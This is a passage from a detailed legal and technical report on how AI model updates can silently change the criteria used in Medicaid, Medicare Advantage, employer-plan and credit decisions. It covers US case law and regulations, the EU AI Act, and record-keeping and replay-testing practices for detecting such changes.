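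The litigation also revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which lowered the hours of many people who had it. Arkansas had thus changed its criteria in two ways, deliberately by replacing the nurses' judgment with an algorithm and unknowingly by using software that did not follow the algorithm's rules.

Colorado's benefits system had the second problem on a larger scale. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron describes how programmers incorrectly translated more than 900 rules for Medicaid, food stamps and other programs into code. The system denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that the law did not contain. Citron argues that programmers who distort a policy have in effect made a new one, without the notice and public comment required when an agency makes law.

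### Is a model update a change of policy?

An agency challenged over a model update could reply that it has only made a mistake. The cases on changes of position involve officials who reversed a view, dropped a practice or repealed a regulation, but no official takes a view when a vendor replaces a model. If the new model wrongly rejects Mrs. Dunne's therapy note, the agency would say, she should appeal, as she would if a clerk had misread the date.

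The comparison with a clerk works only for isolated mistakes. A model that systematically rejects two-day-old notes treats a whole class of people differently, as a new rule would. Citron's argument and the Fifth Circuit's focus on what an agency does in practice both support treating such a shift as policy. The weakness of this view is that any widespread software bug would count as policy, even one the agency would fix as soon as it found out.

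The published criteria are a better way to tell an error from a change of policy. If they allow notes up to three days old and the updated model rejects a two-day-old note, the agency has made an error by breaking its own rule. The Supreme Court has held since *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954) that agencies must follow their own regulations. If the criteria require only "recent" records, a three-day limit and a shorter one are both permissible, and choosing between them usually counts as policy. A silent switch from one to the other then looks like a policy change that nobody authorized.

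Whether the shift is an error or a new policy affects what the agency has to do next. It must correct an error and should reopen the affected cases. It may keep a new policy if it acknowledges the change, explains it and follows any required procedure. Until it does, people denied under the unexplained limit would have a good argument for a new decision. Once the agency learns of the shift and leaves the model in place, it can no longer describe the shift as an accident.

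The presumption of regularity could still protect an agency that denies any change. In the e-cigarette case, the companies asked the Court to question officials' account of which memo they had used. Judges may be more willing to consider evidence from a replay or vignette test, because it shows how the system decides cases and requires no inquiry into officials' motives. But the challenger would first need access to the system or its records, and a court reviewing an agency decision usually considers only the material that was before the agency at the time.

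### Federal guidance on agencies' use of AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the general rules for AI in federal agencies. Its memo M-25-21, from April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Systems that decide access to government benefits would normally qualify. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Senior officials can waive these practices in particular cases.

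The memo also requires continued monitoring, which should be able to detect changes to a system after deployment. This requirement comes closest to a duty to look for silent drift, but it doesn't prescribe a replay test or limit how many decisions may change. A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, encourages contract terms that require vendors to give notice before they add new AI features. An agency that followed both memos would be more likely to know about a model update, and so better able to acknowledge and explain any change in its decisions.

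Neither memo requires an agency to tell applicants that its system now applies a criterion differently. A 2024 memo had required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, but M-25-21 does not include this notice among its minimum practices. The memos are instructions from one part of the government to another, so applicants generally can't sue to enforce them and would have to rely on the APA, the publication rules or due process instead.

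### WISeR: private vendors reviewing Medicare requests

Traditional Medicare's six-state experiment with prior authorization, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), raises many of these issues. It is due to run for six years. CMS chose a private technology company for each state to review requests for services such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and certain knee operations. The companies use AI to help with the reviews, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request doesn't meet Medicare's requirements.

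WISeR formally leaves Medicare's coverage criteria unchanged, and the companies must apply them. But the criteria leave room for judgment, and six companies with different models could apply them differently. A patient in Ohio might be refused a nerve stimulator that a patient in Texas with the same medical history would receive. If one company's model became stricter after an update, CMS might not know unless it tested the system or examined the company's decisions.

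The companies also have a financial reason to be strict, because CMS pays them a share of the savings from care that Medicare doesn't cover. CMS adjusts their pay for the quality of their work, which weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed private insurers to appoint the officers who heard certain Medicare appeals, partly because the insurers paid claims with federal money and so had no stake in the outcome. WISeR companies do have a stake, which gives patients an argument that the insurers' critics lacked in 1982. The comparison is imperfect, since the companies' reviewers make the first decision and don't hear the final appeal.

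A provider whose request fails can resubmit it with more documents as often as necessary. It can also provide the service anyway, bill Medicare and appeal if Medicare refuses to pay. Judges in the ordinary appeals process don't have to accept the company's reading of the criteria. But the provider has to deliver the care before it knows whether Medicare will pay. A hospital might take that risk for a $500 injection but not for an implant that costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a stricter reading could last longest for the most expensive treatments.

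## What the law requires of health insurers and other private deployers

Larkfield is a private company, so most of the rules that would bind a public agency don't apply to it. The Administrative Procedure Act covers federal agencies, and the constitutional right to due process protects people against the government. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999), the Supreme Court held that private insurers in Pennsylvania were not acting for the state when they stopped paying for an injured worker's treatment while a reviewer decided whether it was necessary, even though state law authorized and regulated the practice. The year before, the Ninth Circuit had treated coverage denials by private Medicare plans as government action, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling and told the lower court to reconsider.

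The change-in-position doctrine requires agencies to acknowledge and explain a change in their criteria, but private insurers have no such general duty. An insurer's duties depend largely on who provides the coverage. Medicare Advantage plans follow Medicare's rules, most employer plans follow a different federal law, and state law governs much of the rest. An insurer's contracts with its members can add to these duties.

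### Criteria that Medicare Advantage plans must publish

A Medicare Advantage plan may write its own coverage criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, such as when a general Medicare rule needs more detail before a plan can apply it consistently. Federal regulations (eCFR) require the plan to publish the criteria, the evidence for them and its reasons for adopting them. If the plan is adding detail to a general rule, it must also show that the detail is highly likely to do patients more good than harm, including harm from delayed care.

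An example in CMS's *Instructions for Populating the Analysis of Internal Coverage Criteria* suggests that Larkfield's one-day limit on therapy notes is a coverage criterion, though Larkfield might argue that it is only a paperwork standard. If Medicare covers a treatment for "severe chronic pain" and a plan defines "severe" as a score above 6 on a pain scale, CMS counts that number as an internal criterion. Larkfield's limit similarly uses a number to define "recent." The comparison isn't perfect, because the age of a note describes the patient's file rather than her condition, but Mrs. Dunne loses the same care either way. If the limit is a criterion, Larkfield would need clinical guidelines or research to support it, and its engineer had only a complaint about old paperwork.

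Each plan also needs a utilization management committee to oversee its rules for reviewing care. A medical director must lead the committee, most of its members must be practicing physicians, and at least one of those physicians must be independent of the plan. The plan may not use a review policy or procedure until the committee has approved it. The committee must review them all at least once a year and record the reasons for its decisions. If a prompt edit counts as a policy or procedure, an engineer who makes one without telling the committee could put Larkfield in breach. A vendor's update is harder to classify that way because nobody at Larkfield wrote or adopted it.

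### The 2024 memo on AI

CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo sent to all Medicare Advantage plans on February 6, explains how these rules apply to AI. Plans may use algorithms to help make decisions, but they remain responsible for following the rules and must consider each patient's circumstances. For example, a plan can't end nursing-facility care based only on a predicted length of stay, and must first reassess the patient.

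CMS wrote that because published criteria are "static and unchanging", "artificial intelligence cannot be used to shift the coverage ...". "Unchanging" isn't quite right, since plans do revise their criteria, but they are supposed to do so openly. CMS added that software can't apply internal criteria that the plan has not made public.

The ban on shifting criteria might cover only plans that use AI to change their rules, in which case it wouldn't cover an update that nobody at Larkfield noticed. The ban on unpublished criteria avoids this problem, because if Larkfield's model rejects every note older than a day, it is applying an unpublished limit, whatever the engineer intended. Larkfield could reply that anyone who applies the word "recent" has to draw a line somewhere. That defense is reasonable for one reviewer's judgment about one file, but weaker for a cutoff that a model applies to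 every file.

The memo is guidance, so its force comes from the regulations it interprets. The requirements on published criteria and committee approval were still in the regulations in July 2026. CMS has not added specific rules on AI. It proposed some but left them out of its April 2025 final rule, while planning to explore the subject again, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *CMS Releases CY26 MA Part D Policy and Technical Changes Final Rule*. CMS also put off proposals on internal coverage criteria, as the American Hospital Association's *CMS releases final rule 2026 Medicare Advantage prescription drug plans* (2025) reports. President Trump has revoked an executive order on AI that the memo cites, but CMS cited it only to support a definition that also appears in a statute.

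A plan that CMS penalized under the memo could cite *Allina*, the case on Medicare's broad notice requirement. It would argue that the ban on shifting criteria is a new legal standard, which CMS should have opened to public comment. CMS could answer that the regulations already bar plans from denying basic benefits under criteria the rules don't allow. This answer works well for an unpublished one-day limit, but less well for a subtler change, such as a model that gives more weight to having a daughter who lives nearby.

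Patients have more protection once a plan has approved their request. The plan can't later deny that care as medically unnecessary, and it can reopen the decision only for good cause or on reliable evidence of fraud. If Larkfield approved Mrs. Dunne's stay in March, an April update could not undo that approval, but it could affect a request for more days.

### What federal auditors would see

CMS can warn a Medicare Advantage plan, require it to correct its practices, fine it or stop it from enrolling new members. For 2024, CMS planned to audit plans serving about 88% of Medicare Advantage members and have physicians reread some of the denied requests.

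Under CMS's proposed *Medicare Part C Utilization Management (UM) Audit Protocol and Data Request* (CMS-10913), auditors would examine the criteria more closely. They would choose up to 20 services and check whether the plan had published its criteria and whether the committee had approved them before use. The plan would have to list every version of the criteria in force during the year and hand over any decision trees, algorithms and other tools it uses to communicate criteria to staff who decide cases.

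These checks would work best for changes that someone wrote down. Larkfield would have to produce its memo on support at home if reviewers used it. It is less clear whether Larkfield would have to produce its prompt, because a prompt instructs a model rather than staff. A vendor's update would leave no new version to list. Auditors could also read denial letters, but Mrs. Dunne's letter would cite the fifth criterion in its usual wording, so auditors would have to compare files from before and after the change to notice it.

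In April 2026, CMS also rolled back some health equity requirements for utilization management, according to AAMC's *CMS Releases CY27 MA and Part D Policy and Technical Changes Final*. CMS no longer requires plans to publish a yearly comparison of prior authorization results for low-income or disabled members with those for everyone else. That comparison might have revealed a change in criteria that mainly affected poorer patients.

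### A promise that clinicians would decide

Medicare Advantage members can appeal their own denials, but they generally can't sue a plan for breaking CMS's rules. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and families are relying on their insurance contracts instead. They sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth and naviHealth had used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. The algorithm estimates how long a patient will need care.

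In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on those subjects. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith proceed. In its "evidence of coverage", the document that sets out a member's benefits, UnitedHealth had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A court can decide whether the company kept this promise without deciding what Medicare covers. In June 2025 Tunheim confirmed that the contract claims were limited to the terms of such documents.

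This approach would help only some victims of silent drift, because the promise covers who makes the decisions but not how strict they are. Suppose a doctor at Larkfield studies every file, but a new model puts "no recent records" at the top of the screen. The doctor still makes each decision, so Larkfield has kept a promise like UnitedHealth's even if denials have doubled. A claim that Larkfield had misread Medicare's criteria would probably fail for the same reason as the claims that Tunheim dismissed.

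Contract law has one advantage for patients, which is that a company can usually breach a contract without meaning to. An insurer that had promised to accept notes up to three days old could therefore be liable even if a vendor's update caused the breach. The duty of good faith is less useful here because, under Minnesota law, an honest mistake generally doesn't breach it.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) disputes the central allegation, arguing that only physicians deny coverage and that they do so case by case, without relying on nH Predict. NaviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, who may approve care but not deny it, and about 122 medical directors, who decide the cases coordinators refer to them.

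The company acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies, but points out that Medicare requires regular assessments anyway. Even if doctors ignore the prediction, the timing of reviews can affect patients, much as a routing threshold can. If each review had an independent 10% chance of ending a patient's coverage, a second review during the stay would raise the total chance to $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$.

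### The order to produce older records

UnitedHealth objected to giving the plaintiffs any documents from before July 2019, when it says it began using nH Predict. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected that limit in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated March 9. She ordered the company to produce policies, procedures and training records from January 2017 onward, because "whether and how UHC changed its practices" when it adopted the tool was directly relevant. The table shows the main parts of her ruling.

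| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Policies and training on nursing-facility claims since 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where the company says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict |
| Documents on nH Predict's design, purpose and use | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind nH Predict |
| Pay, evaluation and discipline records since November 2017 for staff who recommend post-acute care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
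| Documents on expected savings in post-acute care | Companywide revenue and profits |
| Its AI Review Board's records on nH Predict | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

The older records could show whether managers began telling staff to follow the predictions more closely, but they are less likely to show whether the algorithm itself changed. Without its code, data and rules, the plaintiffs can't run old cases through successive versions in a replay test. Elkins did not consider this material relevant to the contract claims, which makes sense if the alleged breach is that software replaced clinicians. In a lawsuit over silent drift, the same ruling could deny plaintiffs the best evidence. They would need to identify a promise that the change in the software itself had broken.

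### When naviHealth's role began

Elkins also wrote that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, but the Senate subcommittee report she cited describes the insurer moving this work to naviHealth in 2021. According to the company's filing, naviHealth began providing "certain" services for the insurer's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019. NaviHealth probably did part of the work from 2019 and took over the rest in 2021, although the filing doesn't describe a second stage.

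How much of the increase naviHealth could explain depends on when it started. If it started in 2021, it could not have caused the rise between 2019 and 2020. If it started in July 2019, the 2019 rate already includes six months of its work and can't be used as the rate before it started.

Whichever date is used, the Senate figures are not direct evidence for the lawsuit. They count requests for admission to a facility, whereas the named plaintiffs' cases concern decisions about continuing a stay. The figures also include the two types of hospital for which the company says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict. The company also says that doctors never relied on the tool to refuse admission and that coordinators have not used it in admission reviews since May 2023. The second claim implies that coordinators did use it before then, which fits the January 2022 slide about nH Predict that UnitedHealthcare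 disputed. Elkins was deciding which documents were relevant, and did not find that nH Predict had caused the increase.

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which bars some lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that the request came more than a year too late. The plaintiffs want damages for overpaid premiums, on the theory that a plan without the promised review by clinicians was worth less than its members paid. If the court accepts this theory, members might recover money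 without proving that a particular denial was wrong. It would also be easier to sue over a change in a decision system if the change broke a promise in the contract.

### Employer plans and consistent decisions

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most health plans that private employers provide. A regulation under this law comes close to requiring plans to check for silent drift, because each plan must have safeguards designed to ensure and verify that its decisions follow the plan's documents and that, where appropriate, it treats people in similar situations consistently.

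The regulation also gives members access to internal criteria. If a plan relies on an internal rule or guideline to deny a claim, it must include that rule with the denial or offer a free copy. A member can ask for documents that show compliance with the consistency safeguards. For health claims, she can also request any policy statement about the denied treatment for her diagnosis, even if the plan did not rely on it.

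Suppose Larkfield also runs an employer's plan and denies a 50-year-old woman nursing-facility care because her therapy note is two days old. If the limit on the note's age comes from an instruction in the prompt, it looks like an internal guideline, and she has a good argument that she is entitled to a copy. If it comes from a vendor's update, there may be no text to disclose, but she could still ask how Larkfield verifies that it treats similar patients consistently. The regulation doesn't require any particular test, but a replay test would be a much better answer than a statement that nobody had edited the criteria.

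Members can sue for denied benefits, and the Department of Labor can enforce the law. Most plans give their administrator discretion to interpret the terms, in which case courts usually overturn only unreasonable decisions. Inconsistency can help show that a decision was unreasonable. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, considers whether an administrator has interpreted the same words consistently, along with four other factors. This resembles the change-in-position doctrine, but the court weighs the inconsistency instead of requiring an explanation for every change.

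Employer plans must also tell members about a material reduction in covered services within 60 days of adopting it. This duty would apply if an employer removed nursing-facility care from its plan. It is less likely to apply if a model's use of an existing term becomes stricter, because nobody has adopted a reduction.

### State laws on AI in coverage decisions

State rules on coverage decisions apply to insurance that individuals and many smaller employers buy, but not to Medicare Advantage or to employers that pay their workers' claims from their own funds.

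Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified clinician must make that decision. Insurers must apply any AI tool fairly and equitably, and the tool must take account of the patient's own medical history. Insurers must also periodically review the tool's performance, use and outcomes, and let state regulators inspect it.

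A review of outcomes could catch a vendor's update, but SB 1120 doesn't require insurers to compare the new version with the previous one. An insurer might check only accuracy, which can rise even when the criteria change. The law also doesn't set a schedule for the reviews.

Other states followed in 2025. Maryland requires similar reviews at least every quarter. Texas bars automated systems from making any part of a decision to deny care as unnecessary, and its insurance commissioner may inspect the systems at any time. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent judgment.

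Most of these rules concern who makes the decision. EviCore, for example, could probably comply with most of them while turning its "dial" toward more denials, because a doctor issues each denial.

### What an announced change looks like

Some states require insurers to announce changes in their review rules. Illinois insurers, for instance, must give providers at least 60 days' written notice before a new or amended prior authorization requirement takes effect.

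The *2026 InterQual Update Summary* is an example of a detailed announcement. Labeled "notice of material amendment", it lists changes effective August 15, 2026, to InterQual, a commercial set of medical criteria that many insurers use. Many entries show the old wording, the new wording and a reason.

| Treatment | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hysterectomy for abnormal bleeding before menopause | Doctors no longer have to rule out or treat thyroid disease if they don't suspect it | Thyroid testing is sometimes unnecessary |
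| Hysterectomy for fibroids | Separate paths for patients under 45 and those 45 or older | Older patients with abnormal bleeding need a check for cancer first |
| Opening a blocked heart artery after clot-dissolving drugs | Earliest time moves from three hours to two | The procedure is appropriate when the patient meets the criteria |
| Diagnostic laparoscopy, a look inside the pelvis | Infertility is no longer a listed reason | Low usage |

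Some of these changes make approval easier and others make it harder. The reasons given for them vary in quality. The one for the heart procedure is circular. Low usage might lead a publisher to shorten its list, but it doesn't show that an infertile patient no longer needs the procedure. Even so, a doctor can see what changed and prepare the next request to match.

Insurers adopt the new InterQual criteria on different dates. Priority Health announced that it would use its own modified version from July 13 (*We'll use 2026 InterQual criteria starting July 13*). Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Rhode Island gave two months' notice that its criteria for some genetic tests would change on August 1 (*InterQual criteria updates*, 2026). Because each insurer announced a date, a doctor can tell which version applies.

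Larkfield could give a similar notice in one line, stating that it had cut the maximum age of therapy notes from three days to one, and why. But such a notice covers only the written criteria. If an insurer adopted the new InterQual text and its model later began to apply that text more strictly, the notice would still be accurate but would not reveal the change.

### Reasons for refusing credit

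When US lenders refuse credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require them to state the principal reasons or tell applicants that they can request them. Citing internal standards or a failing score isn't enough. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered, even when an AI system scored the application.

A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so its criteria can change without affecting the denial letter. Suppose a lender's model requires two years in the applicant's current job, and an update at the end of March raises that to three. Someone with 30 months in her job would be approved in March and refused in April. The April letter could truthfully give "length of employment" as the reason without revealing that 30 months had been enough a month earlier.

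An update can still break the rule if it makes the stated reasons wrong. Many lenders use separate software to select the reasons for each letter. If the lender updates the scoring model but not that software, the letter might cite low income when the new model gave the applicant a low score because of her time in her job.

Regulation B excuses an unintentional electronic or clerical error in these notices, but only if the lender shows that it had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. The lender must also correct the error as soon as possible after finding it. A lender that checks its stated reasons after every model update would have a much better claim to this defense than one that never does.

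### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates changes to AI systems directly. Its strictest duties for decision systems apply to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, and deciding on public benefits, including health care, for public authorities. A private insurer's system for approving individual treatments isn't clearly on the list unless the insurer acts for a public authority.

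A substantial modification is a change after the system's release that its provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. The provider must reassess the system after such a change. A deployer that makes such a change takes on the provider's legal duties.

This definition doesn't depend on whether anyone meant to change the criteria, but many silent changes would fall outside it. In the lending example, the system still assesses creditworthiness after the update, so its purpose is the same. Moving the limit from two years to three would meet the definition only if it affected compliance, for example by making the system less accurate than the Act requires.

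The duties on logging and monitoring cover more changes. High-risk systems must automatically record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. Providers must monitor how their systems perform for as long as the systems are in use. Deployers must monitor the systems according to the provider's instructions and keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. A lender that deleted its logs after six months could not use them to compare this December's decisions with last December's.

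These high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for the uses described here. A private company's system already in use when the duties start is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterward. A lender could therefore keep an older system outside these rules for years if it made only small changes.

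### When nobody intended the change

Suppose a vendor updates a model and the system starts applying a stricter limit without the deployer noticing. The table shows how far each set of rules would cover this change and who could enforce those rules.

| Rules | Would they reach the change? | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Probably, if the model now applies an unpublished criterion | CMS; members can appeal only their own denials |
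| Insurance contract | Only if the change breaks a promise in the contract | Members |
| ERISA | Probably, if similar claims get different decisions or the plan has no adequate way to verify consistency | Members and the Department of Labor |
| California's SB 1120 | Indirectly, through the duty to review outcomes | State regulators |
| State notice rules | Probably not, because the insurer adopted no amendment | Mainly state regulators |
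| US credit rules | Only if the stated reasons become inaccurate | Applicants and federal regulators |
| EU AI Act | As a substantial modification, only if it affects compliance or purpose; monitoring duties apply regardless | National authorities |

Mrs. Dunne therefore has fewer ways to challenge the one-day limit than the 50-year-old in Larkfield's employer plan. The younger woman can ask Larkfield for evidence that it treats similar patients consistently, then argue in court that it doesn't. Mrs. Dunne can appeal and may well win her nursing stay, but Larkfield won't have to drop the limit for the next patient as a result, though CMS could require it to if it found out about the limit.

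## Version control, change approval and the records that show stability

If CMS asks Larkfield in June whether its criteria have changed since March, Larkfield will need the right records, saved in March, to answer with evidence. By June the vendor may have replaced the model, and someone may have uploaded a new memo on support at home.

### What to save with each decision

A good record would let a stranger run the case again. For Mrs. Dunne's request, Larkfield would need to save the following.

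| Item | What her record contains | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Her file as it arrived, with the date and time | The age of a therapy note depends on the request date |
| Model | The vendor's exact model ID and the settings | An alias may since have moved to another model |
| Prompt | The full text that the model received, and the template's version number | Someone may have added an instruction, such as the one on outdated records |
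| Retrieved passages | The memo and the two past cases, word for word | Staff may have edited or deleted them |
| Search index | The number of a saved copy of the document store, with the embedding model and search settings | The search might now return other cases |
| Threshold | 0.80 | Her score of 0.74 means nothing without it |
| Reviewer instructions | The training guide and screen layout in use that day | Reviewers may since have learned a stricter reading |
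| Output | The assessment of each criterion and the score | The new output needs something to be compared with |
| Human edits | The reviewer's decision, reasons and corrections to the assessment | Otherwise a change in the model looks the same as a change in the reviewers |

Larkfield needs only one copy of the document store for each refresh, because each record can refer to that copy by number.

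Even with a perfect record, rerunning a case won't always produce the same score, because the model's output varies. If Mrs. Dunne's file scored anywhere from 0.68 to 0.82 in repeated March runs, a single score of 0.70 in June is weak evidence of whether the criteria changed. Larkfield should save repeated runs for a fixed set of test cases, and can save a single run for everything else.

### Hashes and timestamps

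If Larkfield could rewrite a March record in June, the record is weak evidence of what happened in March. Cryptographic hashes help reveal such changes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long for SHA-256, a common hash function. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing "three days" to "one day" in the file gives a completely different one. There is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

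Larkfield can link its records in a chain. If $r_i$ is the $i$th record and $H$ is the hash function, then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, r_i)$$

where $\Vert$ means joining the two pieces of text. Altering record 500 changes its hash and every later one. Larkfield could still recalculate the whole chain, so each night it should send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service, which signs it with the date. An altered March record would then no longer match the hash that the service signed in March. The service never receives a patient's file. Larkfield should also add random characters to each record before hashing it, so that nobody can identify a short record by guessing its contents.

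Hashes can't show that a record was true when Larkfield made it. If a doctor signs a denial after 1.2 seconds, as ProPublica reported of Cigna's reviewers, the log still shows an intact record of a review. Hashes also can't show that the log is complete, because Larkfield could leave a decision out. If Larkfield numbered its decisions and printed the number on each letter, a hospital could check that its own case is in the log.

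Another gap is that Larkfield can hash the name of the vendor's model but not its weights, so the hash stays the same if the vendor replaces the weights and keeps the name. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can hash the weights directly. A hash also doesn't show how much a change matters, because correcting a typo alters it as completely as cutting a time limit.

### Letting code apply the rule

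Larkfield could also give the model fewer chances to change the criteria. At present, the model works out how old a therapy note is and also decides how old is too old. Instead, it could extract only the date of the note, and ordinary code could accept the note if

$$t_{\text{request}} - t_{\text{note}} \leq 72 \text{ hours}$$

A new model might still misread a date, but it couldn't change the limit. If an engineer changed 72 to 24, version control software would record who edited that line of code and when. The extraction step is also easier to test, because the file contains the right answer.

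In *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, Sun (2026) tested this kind of separation on small invented tasks. In one, a model had to create a calendar event from a request that lacked up to four details, such as the date or the duration. One design let the model decide whether to ask a question or go ahead. The other had the model judge only whether the details were complete, and a fixed rule made it ask if they weren't. With all four details missing, the first design succeeded in 10% of runs and the second in 100%. These results come from a small IBM model with ten runs per scenario, so they are weak evidence of how large the benefit would be at an insurer.

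The experiment also shows that separation makes errors easier to trace. With a Llama model, the second design succeeded only 75% of the time when one detail was missing. In the main failures, the model correctly identified the duration as missing and the rule correctly called for a question, but the next step generated a question about something already known. Restricting that step to the missing details raised success to 100% without changing the rest of the system. Larkfield could similarly tell whether a denial came from a misread date or from the limit itself.

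Code suits some criteria much better than others. Whether care at home is practical for Mrs. Dunne depends on the stairs and on her daughter's health and job. A rule that counted any relative within fifteen minutes as adequate support would be consistent but often wrong. Even the 72-hour limit removes some useful discretion, since a reviewer might sensibly accept a note 73 hours old if the therapist was away for the weekend. Programmers can also translate a policy incorrectly, as they did in Colorado's benefits system, and the code will then repeat the error in every case.

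### Versioned policies and cited rules

*Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) packages each policy as a numbered module. The module specifies which documents to search, what evidence a decision needs, when a person must review it and what to log, including hashes and timestamps. When the policy changes, the organization adds a new version, and the records of earlier decisions keep the number of the version that governed them.

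In a test on 600 tasks using a small Gemma 4 model, the design with full logging chose the right decision 53.8% of the time. The same model with ordinary document search scored 49.8%, and answering "needs review" every time would have scored 45.3%. The design was much better than ordinary search at identifying which cases needed human review. But it produced a complete record for every decision, including the 46% that were wrong.

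Adding fixed rules that could override the model raised accuracy to 61.2%. The rules changed 401 decisions, of which 181 went from wrong to right, 137 from right to wrong and 83 from one wrong answer to another. The effect varied widely by task.

| Task | Accuracy without fixed rules | Accuracy with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting conflicts between policies | 40.7% | 100% |
| Checking compliance | 63.3% | 65.3% |
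| Answering questions about a policy | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| Classifying risk | 70.7% | 47.3% |

The right answer to all 150 conflict tasks was "needs review", so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. On the other 450 tasks, the fixed rules lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that code should take over only where a policy is explicit. Their results may also be optimistic, because they had studied the system's errors on these same tasks while developing it.

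They also combined accuracy, evidence and record-keeping into a single score for "governance readiness", then varied the weight of each part. Plain keyword search came first in 34% of the weightings, although it made the right decision only 28.5% of the time. A deployer should be wary of a vendor that offers one overall score for auditability.

In the playbooks that Badhe and Tiwari derived from labeled examples, the model still decides but must cite a numbered rule. Each playbook had 10 or 11 rules, with exceptions listed before violations. The model cited a rule in 88% to 99.6% of decisions, depending on the benchmark. These citations let the developers count the errors each rule fixed and caused, then lock the reliable rules and repair or delete others. If Larkfield did the same, a jump in denials that cite the records rule would be an early sign of change. But a citation is only a stated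 reason, so it needs the same checks as any other explanation from a model.

The playbooks also made some results worse. On one hate-speech benchmark, the playbook fixed 79 errors but caused 37 new ones. On another, the number of non-hateful posts about protected groups that the model labeled as hate speech rose from 2 to 5 out of 27 (7.4% to 18.5%), though this is a small sample.

The criteria can also change while the playbook stays the same. When three models used the same playbook on the first benchmark, they wrongly labeled 17%, 26% and 34% of the non-hateful posts about protected groups as hate speech. A deployer that replaced its model but kept its playbook could therefore become much stricter.

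### One model update, from test to decision

Suppose the vendor announces that it will retire Larkfield's model and offers a newer version. Larkfield could handle the update in four steps.

1. Classify the change. A new logo on the denial letter needs no test. Anything that alters the configuration needs a replay test, including a model update that the vendor describes as minor. A change that is meant to alter who gets approved also needs the approval of Larkfield's utilization management committee, followed by a public notice.
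2. Test it. Larkfield replays 3,000 recent requests through both versions. Of these, 54 flip to denial and 45 flip to approval.
3. Compare the results with margins set in advance, here 1 percentage point for all requests and 3 points for each group of related cases. Denials rise by 0.3 points overall, with a 90% interval from −0.2 to 0.8, so the update passes. But among the 300 requests with therapy notes one to three days old, 30 flip to denial and 3 to approval. Denials in this group rise by 9 points, with an interval from 6 to 12, so the update fails.
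4. Find the cause. Engineers edit one fact at a time in the flipped files and find that the new model no longer treats a two-day-old note as recent.

Larkfield then has three choices.

| Choice | When it makes sense | What Larkfield publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and release | Code now applies the three-day limit, and the system passes on fresh cases | The three-day limit and the evidence for it |
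| Adopt the stricter rule | The committee finds good evidence that notes more than a day old are unreliable | Revised criteria, the evidence and a notice, all before the rule takes effect |
| Reject the update | The repair fails and there is no good evidence for a stricter rule | Nothing, while Larkfield keeps the old model and looks for another |

Publishing the three-day limit matters even though it changes nothing in practice, because CMS would probably treat any specific limit as a coverage criterion. If an interval crosses a margin, Larkfield should test more cases before releasing the update. Someone other than the engineer who prepared the change should sign the release.

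### What the notice should contain

If the committee adopted the one-day limit, Larkfield's notice to hospitals might read:

> From September 1, we will accept therapy notes for skilled nursing requests only if they are no more than 24 hours old. The limit until then is 72 hours. We are making this change because a patient's ability to walk can change quickly after surgery. Our website lists the studies we relied on and the full revised criteria. About one request in ten relies on a note between one and three days old. In a test on past requests, the new limit raised denials in this group by about 9 percentage points. Please ask for a new therapy note within a day of sending your request. If no therapist is available, you can call us and a reviewer can make an exception. The new limit does not affect requests that we receive before September 1 or stays that we have already approved. Configuration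 15 will replace configuration 14 on that date.

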